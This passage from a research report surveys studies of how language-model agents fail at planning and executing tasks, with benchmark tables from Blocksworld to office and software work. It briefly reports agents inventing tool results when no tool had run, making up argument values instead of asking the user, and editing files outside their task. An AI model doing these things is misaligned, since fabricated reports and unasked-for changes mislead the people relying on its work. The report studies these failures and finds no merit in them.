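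5. Reports of successful planning come from tasks whose steps hardly interfere with each other, or from set-ups in which a person or another program caught the mistakes.

They concluded that a language model should only propose plans, and that a separate program whose checks are guaranteed to be correct should accept or reject them.

#### The Blocksworld tests of 2023

Much of the evidence came from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The arm holds one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks each. GPT-4 solved about 34%. On versions that gave the actions and objects misleading or random names, it solved 0% to 9%, depending on the prompt. Training the older GPT-3 on 1,000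 solved examples raised its score on the ordinary version to only about 20%.

These results fit the claim about retrieval well. The claim about constant time per token is weaker, because a model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and more for a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that asking for written reasoning changes the original question. But a model that reasons at length and then gives a correct plan has still planned without outside help.

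#### The o1 tests of 2024

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely used model trained to reason this way. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested a preview version within a week of its release.

| Test | Problems o1-preview got right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% |
| Misleading names | 52.8% |
| Random names | 37.3% |
| Ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks, at least 20 steps | 23.6% |
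| Recognising that a problem has no solution | 27% |

In 54% of the unsolvable cases, o1-preview wrote a full plan that could not work. It also cost about $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a later paper on o1, the sceptics had shifted to arguing that reasoning models were much better at proposing plans but still needed an outside checker.

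Wang, Li and colleagues found that o1-preview also failed differently from GPT-4. In one puzzle, robots paint floor tiles and can't step on a tile that already has paint on it. GPT-4 broke a rule in nine of ten problems and o1-preview in only three, but neither solved any. In the other seven, o1-preview mostly respected the rules but never found a sequence that finished the floor, a problem with strategy that GPT-4's rule-breaking had hidden.

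### Later reasoning models on the same and harder puzzles

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some problems had up to 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models received the rules, starting state and goal in a formal language and could not use tools. A program checked every plan and accepted any valid one, regardless of length. The researchers also replaced every name with a random string.

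| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat a competition winner on the ordinary version of the tasks and nearly matched it on the version with disguised names. Renaming eliminated all of GPT-4.1's successes, about a quarter of GPT-5's and about 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The best evidence that models retrieve plans instead of working them out has therefore almost disappeared.

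Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised familiar puzzles under their random names in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. Renaming the puzzles reduced the number it solved by seven in each group, so recognition doesn't explain its success.

Performance varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain, where the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in another, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners typically need seconds on a single processor core, while the models need clusters of specialised chips. Conventional planners also keep a clear lead at finding the shortest plan.

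Models differ on the older tests too. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open model of moderate size, does very well on both ordinary and disguised Blocksworld, though it typically writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised problem. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without help on four sets of problems from the sceptics' benchmark, while GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, and its scores varied widely between sets.

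Language models can now plan by themselves, which the models of 2023 generally could not do. Sceptics are still right that a model can return an invalid plan without warning. Their advice to check plans with a program still holds when such a check is possible and a bad plan would have serious consequences.

### HeroBench: fewer slips, and a search that stays hard

These puzzles have few, abstract rules. HeroBench adds arithmetic, a map and a lot of information that the agent may or may not need. Its world has 70 locations, 25 monsters and 208 items. To defeat a given monster, the agent has to find equipment whose attacks and defences suit that opponent, work out every material the equipment requires, and write the whole plan as one program, with no chance to correct anything once the program starts. The easiest of the nine difficulty levels takes about 40 actions and the hardest about 660.

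Anokhin and colleagues ran 180 tasks and separated gear errors, where the plan leaves out necessary items, from execution errors, which include wrong amounts of material and misused map coordinates. Many of these execution errors would count as planning errors under this report's definitions, because the agent makes them while writing the plan. The comparison is therefore between finding a strategy and working out its details.

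| Model | Tasks solved | Gear errors per task | Execution errors per task | Failed on gear only | Failed on both | Failed on execution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 3.32 | 2.59 | 8.9% | 67.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.7% | 3.62 | 6.44 | 5.0% | 77.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.2% | 3.41 | 4.93 | 0.6% | 60.6% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 21.7% | 2.73 | 1.38 | 19.4% | 39.4% | 4.4% |
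| GPT-4.1 | 31.7% | 1.50 | 0.78 | 26.1% | 32.2% | 3.3% |
| o4-mini | 35.0% | 2.12 | 0.44 | 22.8% | 22.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning | 44.4% | 1.58 | 0.34 | 24.4% | 21.7% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 60.6% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 21.7% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 0.83 | 0.10 | 22.2% | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 0.19 | 0.08 | 8.3% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

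Most of the remaining failures came from programs that would not run.

The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4 show the effect of reasoning on a single model. Execution errors fell by 93% and gear errors by just over half. Failures on gear alone rose from 0.6% to 24.4% because, without reasoning, nearly every task with the wrong gear also had execution errors. Counting both columns, failures that involved gear fell from 61% to 46%, so the model had not become worse at choosing gear.

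Anokhin and colleagues conclude that finding the best strategy remains harder for models than carrying it out. That is true of most models in the table, but models can improve at both. GPT-5 made 87% fewer gear errors and 90% fewer execution errors than GPT-4.1, so both fell by about the same proportion.

The errors return when the problem grows. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 55% of the time and Grok 4 succeeded 80% of the time. When the character also had to build up its skills before it could make the equipment, GPT-5 fell to 15% and Grok 4 to 65%. Both models are from 2025, and their successors would probably fail this often only in a larger game.

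### Which planning errors fall in stronger models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, examined plans for more everyday work, such as answering questions with a set of search and image tools. They tested six commercial models and six open ones from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. In the main test, a model had to write a complete plan before acting. A language model then judged whether the plan was correct and which of six types of error it contained, allowing more than one per plan.

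| | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans | 19.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% | 64.1% | 71.3% | 74.5% |
| Misunderstood goal | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Missing subtasks | 33.5% | 17.0% | 9.3% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Violated constraint | 43.7% | 48.2% | 26.4% | 24.4% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| Faulty logic or order | 36.4% | 28.5% | 15.2% | 11.4% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
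| Misunderstood tool | 15.2% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| Invented facts | 9.3% | 24.6% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 3.8% |

All six error types are rarer in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. Missing subtasks fell by 91% and faulty logic by 83%, but constraint violations, in which the model breaks an instruction it was given, fell by only 62%. They are also the most common error by a wide margin in each of the four strongest models.

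The pattern changes when a model only has to choose the next one to three actions in a task already under way. GPT-5 violated a constraint in 5.9% of these cases and made a logic error in 16.3%, down from 31.3% for GPT-4o. A constraint is probably easier to respect for one step than across a whole plan.

Stronger models were also better at changing their plan when a tool failed. Sun and colleagues made an important tool return an error and gave the models a substitute. GPT-4o switched to the substitute in 42% of cases and GPT-5 in 76%. Gemini 2.5 Flash retried the broken tool in 24% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in fewer than 1%.

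Newer models were hardly better at recognizing when a task lacked necessary information, and they usually planned as if they had it. The researchers made some tasks impossible by removing either a necessary tool or necessary information, so the right response was to decline. When a tool was missing, GPT-4o declined 30% of tasks and GPT-5 declined 75%. When information was missing, GPT-4o declined 39% and GPT-5 declined 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 65% of the tasks with missing information, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, declined only 43%.

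Better plans brought only modest gains in completed work. In τ²-bench, which tests agents that serve a simulated customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash revised its plans after a critique from Gemini 3 Pro. The share of plans judged correct rose from 43% to 83.5%, but the average task reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. The automatic judge may have overrated the revised plans. An agent that sees the result of each step may also often be able to succeed with a flawed plan, or fail with a good one.

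### Overlooked requirements in software projects

Zeng and colleagues asked agents to build 50 complete programs, each from a written list of requirements that people had checked. The best combination of agents met 53.5% of the requirements. To find out why agents failed, the researchers sampled 1,000 unmet requirements from runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model proposed a cause for each, and people corrected its labels.

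| Cause | Share of unmet requirements |
|---|---|
| Planning: requirement overlooked | 27.9% |
| Planning: requirement misread or oversimplified | 22.2% |
| Planning: flawed architecture | 5.6% |
| Execution: depended on another feature that failed | 21.0% |
| Execution: only the simplest case handled | 12.5% |
| Execution: technical problem too hard | 3.2% |
| Execution: forgotten during the run | 1.9% |
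| Verification: inadequate tests | 5.7% |

Planning accounts for 55.8% of failures in total. Another 21% are cascade errors, where a feature failed because it depended on another failed feature. Excluding these raises planning's share to about 70%. Very few failures came from a technical problem the agent could not solve. The paper's text puts these at 5.6%, but its table of causes lists them at 3.2% and flawed architecture at 5.6%.

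The agents overlooked more than a quarter of the requirements they failed to meet. Every requirement was in writing, so a vague request wasn't the cause. With 50 to 60 requirements per project, an agent can understand each one and still leave some out of its plan. The study covers only one generation of models, so it can't show whether later models overlook fewer requirements.

#### When the user reveals the requirements gradually

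Raghavendra and colleagues tested newer models and varied how much the agent knew at the start. They ran each of 75 difficult programming tasks in two versions. In one, the agent received the full specification. In the other, a language model played a busy developer who began with a vague request, inspected the agent's code and revealed further requirements one at a time. They used the same tests to evaluate the final code in both versions.

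| Model | Solved with full specification | Solved with gradual requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two strongest models lost about half their successes. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs, allowing more than one label per run. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misinterpretations about 14%. About 12% were requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault of the test rather than the agent.

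The stronger agents found out what the user wanted. By the end of a run, the code written by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 addressed more than 90% of the task's goals on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the code, including its own. Many of those programs still failed the tests because code can address a requirement without implementing it correctly.

### A lasting weakness, or an unclear goal?

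These results support two rival explanations of the remaining planning errors. Either planning is a lasting weakness of language models, or models now plan well and fail mainly because they don't fully understand a goal that nobody has spelled out.

Results on formal puzzles are strong evidence against a lasting weakness in ordering steps. These puzzles state the goal and rules in full, and success rose from zero to the level of specialised programs within a few generations of models. HeroBench shows the same for choosing a strategy, although errors return on larger problems.

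SWE-Interact separates the explanations most directly, because it changed only how the agent received the goal. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 73% of the tasks when the requirements came gradually and 49% when it had them all from the start. Assuming that the full requirements would not have made it fail any task it solved with gradual ones, about two thirds of its failures in the gradual version had nothing to do with an unclear goal. Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of the other third either, because the gradual version took this model about three times as many steps, which gave it more chances to forget a requirement or break working code.

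Unclear goals therefore cause some failures, but not most of them. The software projects support this, since agents there dropped requirements that they had in writing. The best evidence for the rival view is that models' response to missing information didn't change, which suggests that they get better at planning without getting better at noticing what they don't know.

Of the five kinds of planning error, wrong ordering and failure to revise have clearly declined, and poor strategy has declined on problems of a fixed size. Omission is the most persistent, whether the agent drops a stated requirement or never asks for one it needs. This ranking is based largely on comparisons of models from 2024 and 2025, and no study has yet tracked omissions across several model generations on the same long specifications.

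## Execution in software: issuing a correct action

Once an agent has decided on a step, it still has to issue the right command. In software, five errors are common at this point: a malformed call that the harness can't parse, a wrong argument, a syntax error in code, a nonexistent file or folder path, and a repeat of an action that has already failed. Stronger models generally make these errors less often, with some striking exceptions. A growing share of the remaining wrong actions produce no error message.

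### One tool call, from text to reply

A task in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) shows where each error can occur. The agent has to create two blank files in a named folder, but the instructions don't mention that the folder doesn't exist yet. One of its tools, write_file, requires a path and the file's content.

1. The model writes the call as text, often in JSON, a standard format for structured data. If it leaves out a bracket or adds a paragraph of explanation, the harness may be unable to read the call.
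2. The harness compares the call with the tool's schema, which lists the arguments and their types. A call without a path fails here, as does a call to a tool that doesn't exist.
3. The tool runs. Because the folder is missing, it returns an error message. If the agent had sent a Python script instead, a syntax error would show up at this point.
4. The harness adds the reply to the prompt, and the model chooses its next action. Creating the folder solves the problem, while sending the same call again fails again.

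A missing path often starts as a perception error, but researchers usually count it by the command that failed.

A model can write tool calls that the harness can read but that still break the tool's schema. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel tasks, Llama models broke the schema in 33% to 49% of their readable calls, often by giving a place name where the tool needed latitude and longitude. The Ministral 3 models broke it in 3% to 7% of theirs.

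The harness can also drop a correct call. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models and found that some reported tool results when no tool had run. The worst model did so in up to 42.5% of runs. The main cause was the harness, which ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same output contained a tool call. Inventing the result was still the model's error.

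### Repeated failures in GPT-4 and o1

The research organisation METR published an early comparison of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper is best known for estimating how long a task agents can complete, but Kwa, West and colleagues also read failed runs by two OpenAI models, a 2023 version of GPT-4 and the later reasoning model o1, and assigned each run one cause.

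| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repeated actions fell from over a third of failures to about one in 16, while early abandonment rose from a quarter to a half. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall in repetition. If both models' failures had the same mix of causes, a fall at least this large would occur about once in 500 such comparisons. A rise in abandonment as large as the observed one would occur about once in 24, so the evidence for that change is much weaker.

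The rise in abandonment also depends on which tasks each model failed. On the largest set of tasks, GPT-4 succeeded 30% of the time and o1 54%, so o1's failures came from harder tasks. If the sampled runs are typical of that set, roughly 27% of all GPT-4's runs failed because of repetition, compared with 3% of o1's. Abandonment doubled as a share of failures, but on the same assumption it rose only from about 18% to 23% of all runs.

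The two models also ran in different harnesses. Kwa and colleagues gave o1 its own because it seemed to struggle with tools and with responding to feedback. At each step, o1 proposed six commands and scored them, and the harness ran the one with the highest score. A command that had just failed therefore ran again only if it scored higher than the alternatives, which may account for some of the fall in repetition.

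Formatting improved over a longer period. GPT-3 did not follow the required format for tool calls even when the harness included a reminder. GPT-4o could call tools but sometimes wrote a script with a separate command for every line, whereas o1-preview edited files on the same task without trouble.

### SWE-Bench Pro: a strong model that failed through its tools

Results from September 2025 don't fit a simple downward trend. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tested agents on changes to real software that average 107 lines across four files. They had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and choose one cause of failure from a fixed list. Classifications based on 20 turns agreed with human judgements better than those based on 10 or 40.

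The table shows each cause as a percentage of the model's failures, calculated from the published counts. It leaves out some smaller categories.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tool use | Syntax error | Context full | Stuck in a loop | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 70% | 8% | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 18% | 23% | 7% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 5% | 3% | 32% | 19% | 11% |
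| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 39% | 30% | 7% | 1% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 28% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 42% | 23% | 1% | 10% | 12% |

GPT-5 solved the most tasks, yet the judge attributed 70% of its failures to incorrect tool use. It had 380 such failures, compared with 220 for the older GPT-4o, so the high share isn't just a result of having fewer failures of other kinds. Claude Sonnet 4 seldom misused its tools but often filled its context or kept reading files without making a change.

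Limits on the runs may explain part of this. Each agent had at most 50 turns and two dollars per task. In the paper's main results, which mention only the turn limit, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7%. Many of the failures in the table may therefore be runs that the cost limit cut short, and the judge had to attribute these to whatever the agent was doing at the time.

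The judge also read only the end of each run, so it couldn't detect an early mistake that led to a string of bad calls. GPT-4o has 789 recorded failures on a set of 731 tasks, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

*AgentEscapeBench* (2026), a later benchmark that tests agents on unfamiliar tools, found a similar weakness in GPT-5. The model left out a required argument 8.7 times per task on average at the second of four difficulty levels. It was also the only model that regularly used the wrong format for calls. A model can evidently be strong overall and still handle some tool formats badly.

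### Comparing smaller and larger models

The effect of model size is clearest in comparisons within a model family. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models on office-style tasks that required reading and updating a database. The 3-billion-parameter model failed to start the update tool in 89% of tasks. The rate fell to between 1.5% and 3.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and the 32-billion-parameter model made no tool errors.

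*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 224 tasks in which an agent completes the server side of a web application. In 92 of them, the agent also has to set up the software environment. The small Qwen3-8B made 76 errors involving missing paths, compared with 19 for GPT-5. Qwen3-8B failed only about 1.8 times as many tasks, so GPT-5 made roughly half as many path errors per failed task.

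Logic errors were prominent among the stronger models' failures, accounting for 30 of GPT-5's and 49 of Qwen3-Coder-480B's. Qwen3-8B got fewer than a fifth of the 92 applications to start, so setup failures probably hid many of its logic errors.

Basic setup remained a problem for GPT-5 too. It got fewer than half of those applications to start, but the ones that started passed their tests more than 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 78% to start, and those passed their tests about 80% of the time.

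#### Malformed actions in office work

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether agents format their actions correctly. Its 1,600 tasks involve spreadsheets, documents, messages and calendars in seven languages, and the agent must write each action as a single piece of JSON. If the harness finds no JSON in a reply, it sends the model a reminder and lets it try once more, counting the action as malformed only if the second attempt also fails. The benchmark also records whether the agent changed any existing file that it should have left alone.

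| Model | Malformed actions per task | Runs that changed another file | Tasks completed without such changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 17.5% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.60 | 18.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 19.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 26.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.70 | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.60 | 41.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.50 | 50.4% | 12.5% |
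| Qwen3-4B | 4.80 | 52.0% | 11.6% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 5.10 | 49.8% | 10.8% |

Weak models also take more steps, so they have more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only part of the gap. Runs could last at most 30 steps, so EuroLLM-9B produced at least one malformed action for every six steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about one for every 22 steps, if its failed runs were as long as its successful ones. Release date predicts malformed actions less well than overall strength does, since Gemini 3.5 Flash is much newer than GPT-4o but made nearly twice as many.

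#### Repetition in terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two 9-billion-parameter models with the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on text-terminal tasks. All three had the same main problems: repeating steps, disobeying the task's specification and checking their work poorly. The small models failed more often, and a larger share of their failed runs showed each problem.

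Repetition was still common in a 2026 model, although it had nearly disappeared from o1's failures in METR's sample. The two studies measured different things. METR's readers chose one cause per run, whereas the judge in the terminal study could give a run several labels. The judge also counted any pointless repeat of earlier work as repetition, even if that work had succeeded.

Small models were also more sensitive to the format of the commands. One harness required models to write JSON as plain text and send keystrokes to a live terminal. GLM-5.2 had its highest success rate with this harness, at 84%, while Tmax-9B had its lowest, at 47%, compared with 58% in a simpler harness.

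### Why reported errors should shrink

A malformed call or a missing path produces an error immediately, so the agent can correct the mistake on its next step, before anything else depends on it. The agent usually loses little time.

These errors are also easy to target in training, because a harness can count rejected calls without human help and a developer can penalise them automatically. Even a reward for finishing the task discourages them, because an agent that keeps sending bad calls runs out of steps. Roig read 900 runs by three models and credited reinforcement learning for the reliability of the best one, DeepSeek V3.1, because the older DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture and scored lower. The comparison rules out size as the explanation, but not other changes in training.

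Differences between small models also suggest that training affects tool errors. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026) tested open models on diagnosing faults in computer systems. Tool errors, often combined with running out of steps, accounted for about 68% of failures by Microsoft's Phi models but only 10% of failures by Qwen models. When the Qwen models failed, they usually completed the procedure but gave the wrong answer.

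The harness can repair some bad calls itself. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) changed the tools' interfaces, for instance by merging several tools into one. Models often kept calling the original tools by name. When the harness translated those calls instead of rejecting them, success with the merged tool rose by 69 percentage points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 15 for Qwen2.5-14B. The models had chosen a suitable action but expressed it in the wrong form. With some other interfaces, however, rejecting the call and letting the model try again raised success by up to 13 points more than translating it did.

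### Valid but wrong actions

In one *WORLDBENCH* task, an agent works for an office manager in Bologna and has to mark a building case as expired in this year's register. Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote the change into an outdated copy of the register, then into the right one. Both edits were valid, so the tool confirmed both, and the agent got no error message to prompt it to undo the first.

Correctly formatted but wrong actions are more common than badly formatted ones. Ranaldi and colleagues examined 400 failed runs and found that 24.6% came from editing a file that resembled the right one, 15.2% from using the wrong local convention, such as an American date in an Italian document, and only 9.6% from breaking the required format. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) likewise found few arguments of the wrong type but many calls to the wrong tool (24% for Grok 4).

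Many of these incorrect actions begin as errors in perception or planning, such as mistaking an old register for the current one. An agent may also lack a value that the tool requires. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking the user, and the call then passes the schema check.

Gurram isolated the effect of a pure execution error by changing one argument in the model's first call after the model had written it. For example, a request for the weather in London became a valid request for Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In runs where every call went through without an error message, they rose by 44.7 percentage points. The seven models were older or small, so stronger models might notice the wrong city in the reply more often.

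The same experiment shows why these errors are hard to remove through training. A panel of three language models, which compared the answers with brief task descriptions rather than correct values, put the rise at only 2.5 points. An agent rewarded by such a panel would lose almost no reward for sending the wrong argument. Tests of the finished work can also miss damage. In *WORLDBENCH*, about 17% of the runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro met every stated requirement also changed a file that should have stayed the same. Training on the requirements alone would give those runs full reward.

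Errors that produce no error message are also harder to find in an agent's logs. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for analysing millions of agent steps, in which a plain text search can find error messages without a language model. Such a search would miss an edit to the wrong file, because the log shows the same kind of confirmation as for any other edit.

More capable models also take fewer actions that are valid but wrong. From the weakest model in *WORLDBENCH* to the strongest, the share of runs that changed a file other than the intended one fell by about two thirds, from 49.8% to 17.5%. Malformed actions per task fell by 92%. These declines differ partly because a run counts only once however many files it damages, but the gap is large enough to suggest that errors the computer reports decline faster.

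A harness can prevent some of the damage by blocking changes to files outside an approved list. That requires someone to know in advance which files the task should affect, and it doesn't help when the agent enters the wrong value in the right file.

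## Execution over long tasks: how small errors accumulate

Strong models now get most individual commands right, but rare errors add up over a long task. An agent with a 99% chance of carrying out each step correctly has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

Let p be the probability that an agent gets a step right. If the steps are independent, the probability of getting H steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. An agent's horizon length is the number of steps at which its success rate falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives:

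H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy (p) | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When accuracy is close to 100%, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that benchmarks of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on such a benchmark, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

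The formula assumes that every step has the same risk of error, whatever happened before it. It also assumes that the agent never corrects an error, so a single error makes the task fail. Neither assumption holds for real agents. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong, and agents still solved the task in almost a third of the runs that contained a mistake.

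The formula's error depends on how p is measured. Averaging p over whole runs tends to give too short a horizon, because errors that cluster in a few runs leave more of the other runs error-free, and because agents fix some of their errors. Measuring p on short tasks gives too long a horizon if accuracy falls as a run goes on.

### Keeping a running total

To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues told models which steps to take and gave them the facts they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

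The experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. By the formula, a model with a 15-turn horizon has an average step accuracy of only about 95.5%.

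The first turn is easier than the others, though, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. So Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they got the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, but less than in the full task. The models could do each operation but had trouble keeping the total correct while also looking up numbers.

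Larger models lasted for more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink as size increased. Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a scaling law because they had only three or four sizes in each model family. Greater knowledge can't explain the larger models' advantage, since the dictionary was in the prompt. Repeated answers were a poor substitute for size, as Gemma3 12B improved only slightly when the researchers had it answer each turn several times and took the majority answer.

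### Long context and self-conditioning

Models also became less accurate on individual turns as a run went on. One possible reason is long-context degradation, in which a model does worse because it has more text to process. Another is that the text contains the model's own mistakes. Language models learn to continue text in a likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer may be likely. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

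They separated the two effects by replacing the model's earlier answers with a mix of correct and wrong ones, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the run. Any further decline as the share of wrong answers rises must come from those answers, because the length stays the same.

Both effects appeared, but only long-context degradation shrank in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but all three got worse as the researchers added wrong answers to it.

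Training models to reason before they answer removed self-conditioning, at least in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. With reasoning switched on, these models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to think step by step still became less accurate when the history contained mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for being right rather than for continuing the text plausibly. The second is that the set-up deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model considered each turn afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models may therefore have avoided the effect by not relying on those answers, which is possible here because the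 total can be recalculated from the list of words. An agent halfway through a software project can't ignore its earlier mistakes so easily, because they are in the files as well as in the history.

Showing Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns also helped it stay accurate for longer. This works because, in this task, the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. In many other tasks an agent needs older information, and Rakhsha and colleagues found that replacing the history with a short summary made their larger models perform worse.

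#### What self-conditioning costs

Self-conditioning can't explain the short horizons in the running-total task, because Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed at its first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistake to imitate. The effect matters more in ordinary work, where an agent can often succeed despite one error but not despite a long series of them.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in real agents by reading annotations of failed runs on three benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text version of household chores). These estimates are rough because they include agents that kept repeating a mistake or built a bad plan on one, which an agent may do simply because it can't think of anything better. Nobody altered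 the histories of these runs to test the effect, so the cause remains uncertain.

### How many steps fit in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six. Models that reasoned first did far better. The table shows scores from 2025 and the error rate per step that the horizon formula implies.

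| Model | Numbers added in one answer | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

On a test with one addition per question, GPT-5 would score about 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.8%, a difference few people would care about. But on a long list of additions, GPT-5 lasted 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The implied error rates count only errors that remained in the final answer, because a reasoning model can catch a mistake before it answers. Each score also comes from only 20 to 50 runs.

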